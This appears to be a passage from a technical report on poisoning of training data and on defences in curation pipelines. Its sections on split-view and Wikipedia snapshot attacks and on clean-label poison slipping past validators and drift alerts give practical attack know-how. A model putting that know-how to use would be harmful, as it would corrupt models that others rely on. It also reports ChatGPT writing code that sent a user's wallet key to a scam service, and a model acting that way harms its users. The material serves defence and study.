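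Models also lost about five percentage points of accuracy on the Gradient Matching data after SAGE cleaned it. They lost nearly as much after another defence removed only about 225 images, so the missing data can't be the main cause. Something else about the retraining probably differed.

SAGE did less well in harder settings. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still cut attack success from 30% to 10%. Four clean-label backdoors succeeded about 90% of the time or more without a defence, and between 13% and 46% of the time with SAGE. Another method, FLARE, did better against all four but reduced accuracy to around 50%.

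The choice of verified clean examples mattered more than their number. Drawing them at random instead of evenly from each class made SAGE remove several times as many clean images, between 1,500 and 2,200, because images in some classes had no verified clean example to resemble.

SAGE also assumes that the verified poison resembles the rest of the poison. An attacker could break this assumption by making the poisoned images differ more from one another, which would probably make them less effective, or by running two unrelated attacks, since the expert might find only one. The experiments tested neither an attacker who adapts to SAGE nor a mistake in the verified set.

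The harder practical problem is getting the first two poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a developer would need to check about 200 random images to come across two. If inspectors caught only 14% of the poison, as in Zeng and colleagues' study, they would have to check about 1,400 images to flag two poisoned ones, and they would also mistakenly flag about 130 clean ones. Visual inspection therefore cannot supply the verified set, which has to come from a more reliable source, such as a forensic investigation after an attack is discovered.

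## Poisoned and defective samples found in real datasets

Researchers who poison a dataset for an experiment know which samples are bad, but nobody has a full list of the bad samples in a dataset gathered from the web. An audit of web data may show that outsiders could have poisoned it, that it contains defective samples, or that someone did poison it. There is good evidence of the first two. Evidence of deliberate poisoning is weaker, and it rarely shows whether a selection method kept the poisoned samples.

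### Links whose content can change

Curators of some image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because storing the images would be expensive and sharing them raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from that domain. The buyer cannot change the captions, so if a different picture replaces a photograph captioned "folding knife", every later download pairs the new picture with the old caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this *split-view poisoning*, because the curator and the developer who later downloads the images see different content.

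To measure the exposure, they looked up the domains in ten datasets from two locations in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and then checked which expired domains were for sale. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives a minimum.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
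| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

For LAION-400M, 0.05% is about 200,000 images. Someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had expired before its release.

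An attack also requires that people still download the data. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers then replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy assigned the attacker's label to a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, which made a safety filter classify a chosen image as sexually explicit, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

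The curators of LAION-400M filtered its image-caption pairs with a model before they published the list. This filter does not protect against someone later replacing the image at a listed address, because the model scored the original image. A developer would have to score the images again after downloading them.

### Snapshots taken at predictable times

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers train on its periodic snapshots. At the time of the audit, the English edition made one on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day and copied articles in a fixed order, so an outsider could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but the snapshot keeps any malicious edit that is still there when the article is copied.

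Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They combined this with the timing errors and calculated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would enter the English snapshot. The figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across the other language editions they studied. They made no actual edits. They did not account for account bans or limits on editing speed, which would make a large attack harder, but they also assumed that the attacker would make only one attempt per article.

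### What maintainers changed

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, that discards images whose hashes do not match the published ones.

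Hashes help only if developers check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one supported checking them. Three datasets released after the first version of the audit had no hashes.

Checking images against their original hashes can also discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, and an exact hash check rejects these harmless changes too. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

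The researchers proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or delay releasing each snapshot so that trusted editors' corrections could be applied to it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the audit does not report that Wikipedia adopted either.

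### Wrong labels in public benchmarks

Ordinary errors are much easier to document than attacks. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. They trained a model for each dataset and obtained its predictions on samples it had not trained on. They used these predictions to estimate how often each class received another class's label, and flagged the samples whose labels looked least plausible. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged sample, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random subset of the flagged samples was reviewed. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

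| Dataset | Samples reviewed | Errors confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (images) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

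The average error rate over all ten datasets was 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because nobody reviewed the samples that the models had not flagged. However, not every "error" has an obvious correction. For 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, most workers chose the label the model had suggested. The others included images that showed both classes or neither, and images on which the workers could not agree.

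Most of these figures describe test sets, but training labels from the same process probably contain similar errors. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the errors are mainly systematic. Larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels, which suggests that the larger networks had learned the pattern behind the errors. This is a problem for selection by reducible loss, which works best when errors are unpredictable.

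The error rates also make attacks harder to recognise. CIFAR-10's rate of accidental errors is about the same as the 0.5% poisoning rate in some of the ALA experiments, so a developer who finds that one label in 200 is wrong has no reason to suspect an attack from the rate alone.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

Defective data can produce something that resembles a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for poisoned images in the training data of models that learn to match images with captions. It relies on the finding that poisoned images usually lie far from their neighbours in the model's feature space. When the detector was run on Conceptual Captions with no poison added, the images that stood out were placeholders stating that the real image was no longer available, and 798 similar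 pictures of birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

The outlier detector could flag hundreds of similar cake pictures because it compares images within random batches. The cakes made up about 0.03% of the data, so a batch of 1,024 images would contain 0.36 of them on average. A cake's nearest neighbours in the batch would therefore usually be unrelated images.

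Huang and colleagues suspected that models had learned the cakes as a trigger. They used an optimisation method to recover a trigger pattern from each of two models, then pasted the patterns onto ordinary test images. The attack success rate was 92.4% for their own model and 98.9% for a public model trained on the related Conceptual 12M dataset.

They call this an unintentional backdoor, and they found no sign of an attacker. The success rates show that the patterns work, but they are weaker evidence that the cakes caused the weakness, because optimisation can sometimes find a pattern that fools a clean model too. Comparing models trained with and without the 798 pictures would test the cause more directly. The pictures were in the published dataset, so they had passed whatever checks its curators applied.

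Removing the 10% of images with the highest outlier scores barely affected the accuracy of a model trained on the rest. A diversity-based selector could instead favour such images because they are unusual.

### Propaganda in the candidate pool

The best-documented attempt to influence language models through web content involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages. According to the summary of investigations in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the likely main goal was to manipulate AI systems rather than reach human readers.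 The operation is well established, but the project inferred this purpose from how the sites behave.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive and common source of training data, had extensively archived the articles. Any developer who started from the affected archives therefore had the articles in their candidate pool.

It is less clear whether the Pravda articles survived selection. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the beginnings of texts to see whether it would complete them, and reports signs that models had absorbed the material. Meta removes duplicates and filters its data for quality before training, so any articles the model memorised presumably passed both steps. But the Pravda sites mostly copy other outlets, so the model may have learned the same text from the original source. Its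 training data also ends in December 2023, before the 3.6 million articles published in 2024.

Chatbot answers are even weaker evidence of poisoned training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat false claims that were not in their training data. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) cites research that attributes the problem to *data voids*, topics on which the web has little reliable content, rather than to the volume of propaganda.

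At least one developer has deliberately removed the network from its training data. The TildeOpen team, which built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, excluded the Pravda domains and other sites under EU sanctions by web address. This filter works regardless of how well an article is written, but it can only exclude sites that someone has already identified. The team does not state how many documents it removed and expects some contamination remains.

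### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency (the conversation is public). The code it wrote sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fraudulent service, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba et al., 2025) reports that security experts later traced the service to a larger theft operation, which had posted the service's documentation on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

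To find out whether this was an isolated case, the researchers collected 28,570 pages from known scam sites and had language models turn the content into ordinary programming requests. Four models, in some cases the same ones that wrote the requests, then wrote the code without searching the web. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one scam detector flagged. The researchers also selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious code. Seven models released in 2025 produced malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of these requests. About a quarter of the requests named a scam site, but the rates were similar for the rest.

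Neither figure measures how often ordinary programmers receive malicious code, because the researchers built the requests from scam pages and then kept the most effective ones for the second test. The results suggest that the models learned scam addresses in training, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody found the pages in the training data, and a model might occasionally invent a plausible address that a criminal has also registered.

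The documentation may not be poison in the strict sense either. Its creators clearly meant to steal, but they may have been trying to fool human programmers rather than change a model. The pages are equally hard for a selection method to detect in both cases, because a fraudulent page can look just like good technical documentation. If the pages were in the training data, they passed the developers' filters, but outsiders do not know what those filters were.

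### Other reported cases

Some people openly try to poison AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that false posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries can draw on live web pages, so this does not show that any model trained on the posts. Poison Fountain is also a deliberate attempt to contaminate training data. Zhang and colleagues showed that much of its code can pass real filters, but not that a developer trained a production model on it.

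Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the familiar example for systems that learn from their users. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down in 2016, after 16 hours online, because users had provoked it into publicly posting offensive messages. None of the 2025 and 2026 cases described here links a change in a production model to particular samples in a retraining run.

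Reports about repositories can also confuse poisoned data with other attacks. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, cites malware discovered in May 2026 in a popular model repository on Hugging Face. Malware can harm anyone who runs the file, whether or not they train a model, so this is not a confirmed case of poisoned training samples.

### Why nobody knows how common poisoning is

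There is no reliable figure for how often poisoning happens. Vectra AI found none in the analyst reports and surveys it checked, and incident registers do not provide one either. For example, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) records an alleged trade in poisoning AI models, but its summary is AI-generated and names no affected model or dataset. Even a carefully checked list of incidents would not give a rate without the number of datasets examined.

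Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks that used expired domains by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, they checked domains with more than ten images and found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no attack in LAION-400M.

That search could easily have missed an attack. About 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed by August 2022, mostly for reasons probably unrelated to poisoning. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images. If they had checked 3,000 at random and found no attacks, up to 0.1% of the domains, or about 4,200, could still plausibly have contained one. They also had no copies of the original images to compare with the new ones, only features that a model had computed from the originals.

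Most developers of large models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot make even this kind of check. Developers may not notice a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged, and those who find one may choose not to disclose it. An attack may also go uncounted if a selector removes the poisoned samples, because they look like any other rejected samples unless someone investigates them. Users would notice an attack that visibly breaks a model, so the lack of reports is better evidence against such attacks than against backdoors or small changes in behaviour.

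## How production pipelines organise data curation

A developer who suspects poisoning has to find out where the suspect samples came from, why the selector kept them and which models trained on them. The developer can do this only if the pipeline recorded that information at the time. These checks and records are part of *machine learning operations* (MLOps), the practices and tools for building, deploying and maintaining models in production.

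### The stages and their owners

*A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) draws on 150 academic publications and 48 other documents, such as white papers and company blog posts, published up to September 2023. It is a better guide to what people recommend than to what companies do, and it predates the attacks on instruction-data selection described earlier. The owners listed in the table come mainly from this review, and the table adds the records a team would need to investigate an attack on selection.

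| Stage | What the team checks | What it should record | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Source, legal right to use the data, file integrity | Supplier, time, web address, hash | Data engineers |
| Validation | Fields, types, ranges, shifts in statistics | Rules in force, alerts, who dismissed them | Data engineers |
| Deduplication | Exact and near copies | Which copy stayed, where the others came from | Data engineers |
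| Filtering and selection | Quality, relevance, uncertainty or diversity | Scores, cutoff, selector version | Often unclear |
| Labelling | Agreement between annotators | Annotator, instructions, later changes | Domain experts, data engineers and data scientists |
| Versioning | Whether stored data still match their hashes | Contents of each dataset version | MLOps engineers, data scientists |
| Training | Whether the run uses the approved data and starting model | Dataset, code, settings, starting model | Data scientists |
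| Release tests | Accuracy against a baseline, fairness, security | Test data, results, who approved the release | Data scientists, ML engineers, managers |
| Monitoring | Changes in inputs and performance | Logs and alerts | MLOps engineers |
| Retraining | Whether the conditions for a new run hold | Reason for the run, new data, model replaced | MLOps engineers |

Job titles vary, and some studies in the review treat "data scientist" and "ML engineer" as the same role. Selection has the least obvious owner. Eken and colleagues treat filtering as another name for cleaning, which is mainly data engineers' work, but a data scientist is needed to build a selector that uses a model's uncertainty or gradients. Security experts set requirements at the start of a project and deal with attacks on incoming data. They may never look at the scoring rule, because it appears to be a matter of model quality.

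Companies with many models often move deployment and maintenance to a central team that reuses the same components. If those components include a data selector, the team can test it once for all the models, but a data supplier who learns to exploit it can target every model that depends on it.

### Where one stage can undo another

The order of the stages affects what later checks can find. Deduplication, for example, removes repeated copies of a poisoned photograph that someone has uploaded 100 times, but it can also remove evidence that later checks need. One defence for web data is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. A pipeline that deletes the copies before counting them can't apply this test unless it keeps a list of where each copy appeared.

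Cleaning tools can also direct people's attention away from poison. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, describe CPClean, which decides which incomplete records people should repair first. It works in four steps:

1. Fill each missing value in several plausible ways, which produces many possible versions of the dataset.
2. Work out what a classifier trained on each version would predict for a set of validation samples.
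3. Ask a person to repair the record that is expected to reduce the disagreement between these predictions most.
4. Repeat until further repairs would not change the predictions.

If a product's weight is missing but every plausible weight gives the same validation predictions, nobody needs to look it up. This saves a lot of work on ordinary errors. However, a backdoor usually leaves predictions on clean validation samples unchanged, so a tool like CPClean, which selects records for human review by their effect on those predictions, would have no basis for selecting a poisoned one. CPClean was built for missing values and was not presented as a defence.

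At the training stage, the team also has to check the model it starts from. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. Careful data selection therefore can't make up for a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor.

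Release tests usually compare the new model with a baseline or a fixed threshold. In one workflow that Eken and colleagues describe, a proposed change automatically starts training and testing in an environment that users cannot reach, and a second approval deploys the model. A backdoored model with normal accuracy would pass both the tests and the approval. Some companies give the new model a small share of real traffic before a full release, but this reveals a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger during that period.

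Renggli and colleagues warn that a team can overfit to its test data by reusing the same test cases for every release. Fresh test data avoids this problem, but the obvious source is recent production data, which outsiders can contribute to. A team that refreshes its tests therefore needs a separate, controlled source for at least some of them.

### How data validation works

TensorFlow Extended (TFX) is Google's open-source framework for production pipelines, and its TensorFlow Data Validation component checks the data. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue that such a system is needed because errors in the input can cancel out any gains from a better algorithm. They say developers should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm.

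The validator relies on a *schema*, a list of rules about what each field may contain. A typical set-up has four steps:

1. The tool computes statistics for every field in an initial dataset, such as how often a value is missing, the range of a number and the frequency of each category.
2. It infers a schema from these statistics, and engineers correct it.
3. For each new batch, it computes the same statistics and reports any that break the rules.
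4. It also compares the batch with an earlier one, or the training data with the inputs that the deployed model receives, and reports large differences.

For a field with categories, one measure of difference is the largest change in any category's share:

$$d_\infty(p, q) = \max_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of category $i$ in the two batches. The tool raises an alert if the distance exceeds a threshold the developer chooses.

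TensorFlow's documentation lists the data problems that its tools can find, including empty fields, values outside the expected range, and labels mistakenly included in the model's input. Suppose a marketplace receives two labelled records. Software has damaged the first. The second is a clean-label poisoned sample, a correctly labelled photograph of a kitchen timer with the attacker's logo in the corner.

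| Rule | Damaged record | Poisoned record |
|---|---|---|
| Label is "allowed", "restricted" or "banned" | "alowed" (fails) | "allowed" (passes) |
| Price is present and above zero | missing (fails) | 12.00 (passes) |
| Image is 200 to 8,000 pixels wide | 0 (fails) | 1,200 (passes) |
| Seller has an account number | missing (fails) | 48213 (passes) |

The poisoned record passes because every field has a normal value. The rules do not check what the photograph shows, and even a rule that did would have to detect a logo the developer does not know about.

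The comparison between batches is unlikely to help either. Suppose 80% of the marketplace's labels are normally "allowed", 15% "restricted" and 5% "banned", and the alert threshold is 0.01, or one percentage point. A batch of 10,000 records contains 50 poisoned ones, all labelled "allowed", and the rest follow the usual proportions. The share of "allowed" rises from 80% to 80.1%, a distance of 0.001. In general, a fraction $f$ of such records moves the share by $0.2f$, so the attacker could poison up to 5% of the batch, ten times the lower poisoning rate in the ALA experiments, without triggering the alert.

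Inferring the schema from data adds another risk. If poisoned records are already in the initial dataset, their values help define what is normal, and the tool will accept similar records later. Engineers who review the schema can catch only the values that look wrong to them.

Amazon's open-source library Deequ tests large tables against expectations that developers write as code, for example that a field is never empty. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* explains that many data sources have no integrity checks and often no schema, so a pipeline can't rely on its suppliers' systems to catch errors.

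Schema validation doesn't catch all accidental errors. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) call it necessary but not sufficient, because their own production pipelines had it and still suffered many data corruptions. They also found earlier methods for detecting shifts too imprecise.

Validators could be more useful against poisoning if teams ran them again on the selected data. In the ALA experiment on CIFAR-10, nearly half of the first 100 images selected came from one class. The distance between their class distribution and that of the full dataset is about 0.35, far too large to be chance. A threshold of 0.01 would be useless for such a small batch, because a class's share in a random sample of 100 commonly varies by three percentage points or more. A threshold of 0.15 would rarely trigger an alert for a random batch and would still catch this one. An alert would only be a reason to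 inspect the batch.

### A continuous loop and a batch pipeline

The marketplace could run active learning continuously, using the photographs its deployed classifier receives as the candidate pool. Eken and colleagues list several automatic triggers for retraining, including a fixed schedule, new data, a fall in performance and a detected shift in the inputs. An outsider who submits enough unusual photographs might therefore influence both when the model retrains and what it learns.

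NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor data because a plant's normal behaviour changes. While this data is being collected, an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor so that the detector learns to accept them and misses the real attack later.

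Pipelines for language-model data usually work in large batches. The Allen Institute for AI documented one for Olmo 3, a family of language models released in November 2025 with the training data and code. For web text, the pipeline first applies simple rules to remove unsuitable pages. It then removes exact copies, near copies and repeated passages. Classifiers sort the remaining documents by topic and quality. The final mixture draws on these groups in chosen proportions and can include the highest-quality documents several times.

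When a pipeline repeats documents, enrichment should be measured by counting each document every time it is used. Suppose a pool of a million documents contains 100 poisoned ones, all of which score in the top 5% for quality. The developer discards the lower half of the pool, uses the top 50,000 documents five times each and uses the other 450,000 once. Counting each document once, the poisoning rate rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, an enrichment of 2. But training uses 700,000 documents, counting repeats, and 500 of them are poisoned, so the rate is about 0.071% and the enrichment is about 7. A developer who logs only which documents survived would miss most of this increase.

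The two arrangements give a team different chances to stop an attack. In the continuous loop, annotators look at every selected sample, and retraining a small classifier is cheap. However, a poisoned sample can affect the model within days, and the model then helps choose the next batch. In the batch pipeline, people read only a tiny fraction of the documents, and retraining a large model can be extremely expensive. But the dataset is finished before training starts, so the team has time to examine it. A continuous loop can gain some of that time by holding each selected batch until someone has checked it, but the model then adapts more slowly.

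### Records for audits and rollback

Eken and colleagues recommend keeping versions of data, code, models and experiments, along with the origin and processing history of the data. To investigate a selector, a team needs to link three records through an identifier for each sample, such as its hash:

- **The pool record** lists every candidate, its supplier, when it arrived and any earlier sample from which someone made it.
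- **The selection record** gives the version of the pool and the selector, the cutoff, the score and outcome for every candidate, and how many times training will use it. For an influence method such as LESS, it also needs the target examples.
- **The training record** links each model to its dataset version, code, settings and starting model.

An audit of suppliers depends on rejected candidates and their scores, which teams may want to delete to save space. Suppose a selector keeps 1,500 of 10,000 records, and 60 of those come from one supplier. If the supplier submitted 400 records, 60 is exactly the number expected by chance. If it submitted 100, the expected number is 15, and the team should investigate. The training set alone does not show how many records the supplier submitted. The supplier test in CONCERT requires only the number of records each supplier submitted, so a team that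 can't store everything should at least keep these counts. Scores for rejected records can also show that a supplier is trying many versions of a record until one passes.

The team might link a supplier's accounts through payment details or shared upload addresses, but it has to collect this information at intake.

Once the team identifies a bad supplier, it can look up the supplier's samples in the pool record, find the dataset versions that contain them, and list the models trained on those versions. The list should include any model fine-tuned from an affected one. It should also include selectors and automatic graders, because a grader trained on the supplier's data may have given similar records high scores.

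Removing the poisoned samples and retraining is enough if the selector did not depend on an affected model, but in active learning it usually does. Suppose poisoned photographs entered the marketplace's training set in round 4, and the team discovers them after round 10. The team used models trained on the poison to select photographs in rounds 5 to 10, so the remaining data may still lack useful photographs that the attacker steered the selector away from. The team could instead return to the model from the end of round 3 and repeat the later selections. Honest labels from rounds 5 to 10 are still valid, so annotators would have to label only newly selected photographs. This is possible only if the team saved the model and the pool from each round.

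### Advice from security agencies

The most detailed official advice on protecting training data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The US National Security Agency published it in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends the following steps:

- Before intake, check the dataset for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign it digitally.
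- Record where data came from and every later change in a signed, append-only database, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed.
- Store an edited sample, such as a cropped image, as a new entry.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the database.
- Use anomaly detection and filtering to remove suspicious samples before every training or fine-tuning run.

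The signatures and the database would help with the audits described above, and they make it much harder to alter data after intake. But they can't show that a supplier was honest, because a poisoned sample can have a valid signature and a complete history.

The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in performance probably come from ordinary shifts in the data, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. This is reasonable for attacks meant to make a model unusable, but not for backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues' evidence suggests this would do little against some backdoors.

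NSA and its partners acknowledge that they can't yet prescribe an exact way to filter malicious material out of very large web datasets. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

Newer advice puts more weight on checking data before use. In March 2026, agencies from seven other countries co-signed an updated version of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which covers training data as one part of the AI supply chain. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the additions include quarantining and testing data before fully adopting it. In a pipeline that continuously selects data and trains on it, this would delay training on newly selected data.

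NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary and states that it creates no legal requirement. For poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues cover removing suspicious samples, training methods that limit the influence of any one sample, and recording where data came from. One method they describe, Region of Non-Interest, removes a sample if adding it lowers the model's accuracy, so it would miss most backdoor samples. They also describe *poison forensics*, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training samples responsible. A developer would still need the pool record to trace those samples to a supplier.

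### Duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike this advice, the EU AI Act imposes legal duties, but its two articles most relevant to data curation do not apply yet. They cover *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. A classifier that ranks job applicants would be in this category, but one for product photographs probably would not.

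Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, record where it came from, and examine it for bias and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. A selector that makes the training set less representative could therefore cause a compliance problem even without an attack.

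Article 15 concerns accuracy and security, and explicitly covers data poisoning. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. If a system continues to learn after its release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This duty is relevant to continuous active learning, in which the model's predictions help determine its next training samples.

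These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
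| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also requires technical documentation for high-risk systems that explains how the provider obtained and selected the training data. A general description could satisfy this requirement without a score for every sample, so a provider might comply and still be unable to investigate a supplier.

### Selectors as a point of attack

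None of these texts singles out the selector as something an attacker might exploit. The taxonomy lists six capabilities that someone attacking a predictive system might have, including control over training data and the ability to query the model, but it does not list knowledge of the selection rule or influence over it. The May 2025 guidance mentions selection and filtering only as safeguards. Article 15 is broad enough to cover poisoned samples designed to get past a selector, since they are still an attempt to manipulate the training data, but it does not require providers to test for them.

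A team could follow all of this advice and still let suppliers see their exact quality scores, which would help suppliers write records that get selected. The team could reduce this risk through ordinary security practice by keeping the scoring model and its target examples confidential, limiting the feedback that suppliers receive, and requiring a review before anyone changes the selector. It would also have to test the selector with known poisoned samples, because the suppliers in Ren and colleagues' study succeeded with an inexact copy of the scoring model.

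## What practitioners report about data curation

Official guidance describes the checks and records a team should have, but not how many teams have them. Researchers have studied actual practice mostly by asking practitioners. The most recent study, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked on automotive and safety-critical AI, three in telecommunications, one in industrial automation, and three on foundation models, data services or AI for several industries. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered data quality in general rather than attacks.

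The researchers used *reflexive thematic analysis*. They read the transcripts repeatedly, gave short codes to relevant passages, grouped related codes into themes, and checked the themes against all the interviews. One researcher did the coding. The method treats coding as interpretation, so nobody measured whether a second person would have chosen the same codes. The six resulting themes draw on 45 quoted passages, but this count does not measure how common a practice is. Some participants also came through referrals. The study is good evidence that certain practices exist and of how people reason about them, but it cannot show what share of companies follow them.

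### A model that checks its own training data

An engineer who works with automotive data described a problem with road markings. Annotators mark lanes in scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If someone puts a marking in the wrong place, the automatic checks do not notice, and there are too many scans for people to review them all. The team therefore uses the model to decide which labels to check:

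1. Train an initial model on the annotated data.
2. Run it on all the data and record its loss on each sequence.
3. Treat an unusually high loss as a sign that the annotation is wrong, and rework those sequences.
4. Train the next model on the corrected data.

Using a model's loss to flag labels finds errors on a scale that manual review could not match. But Gopinath and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the model learned from the same kind of annotations it is used to check. Suppose the annotators for the marketplace's classifier misread an instruction and label nearly all slingshots "allowed", although the rules ban them. The team reviews every label with a loss above 2.

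| Photograph and its label | Model's probability for that label | Loss | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, labelled "banned" by a careless click | 0.03 | 3.51 | Yes |
| Slingshot, wrongly labelled "allowed" | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| Slingshot, correctly labelled "banned" | 0.04 | 3.22 | Yes |
| Banned goods with the attacker's logo, labelled "allowed" | 0.99 | 0.01 | No |

The checker catches accidental labelling errors because most toys have the right label. It misses the wrongly labelled slingshots because it has learned the annotators' mistake, and it flags the one slingshot labelled correctly. A reviewer who has read the same instruction as the annotators would then change that label to the wrong one, and the next model would be even more confident in the error.

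Backdoor samples can pass a filter that removes high-loss samples. The model usually learns them early, as it did in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, so their loss is low.

Scoring each sample with a model that has not trained on it, as Northcutt and colleagues did, prevents the model from memorising individual errors. It doesn't help with the slingshots, because the same mistake appears throughout the data. To find those errors, the team needs labels from people who did not use the faulty instruction, including labels for a random sample of the photographs that the checker passed. One participant in the 2026 study insisted on human checks for a similar reason, saying "we cannot automate everything". The study did not measure how many wrong labels the automotive team's method found or missed.

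### Tracing a fault that nobody owns

In a modular self-driving system, engineers can check whether perception, planning or control failed. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into driving commands, so there are far fewer intermediate results to inspect. One participant called this the "pixel to torque" problem. Another said that such a model gives no reasoning trace, so engineers have to find the cause of a fault through experiments. In that participant's example, an uneven mix of regions in the training data had given a model a directional driving bias. A selection method that changes the mix could have the same effect, even if every sample it keeps is correct.

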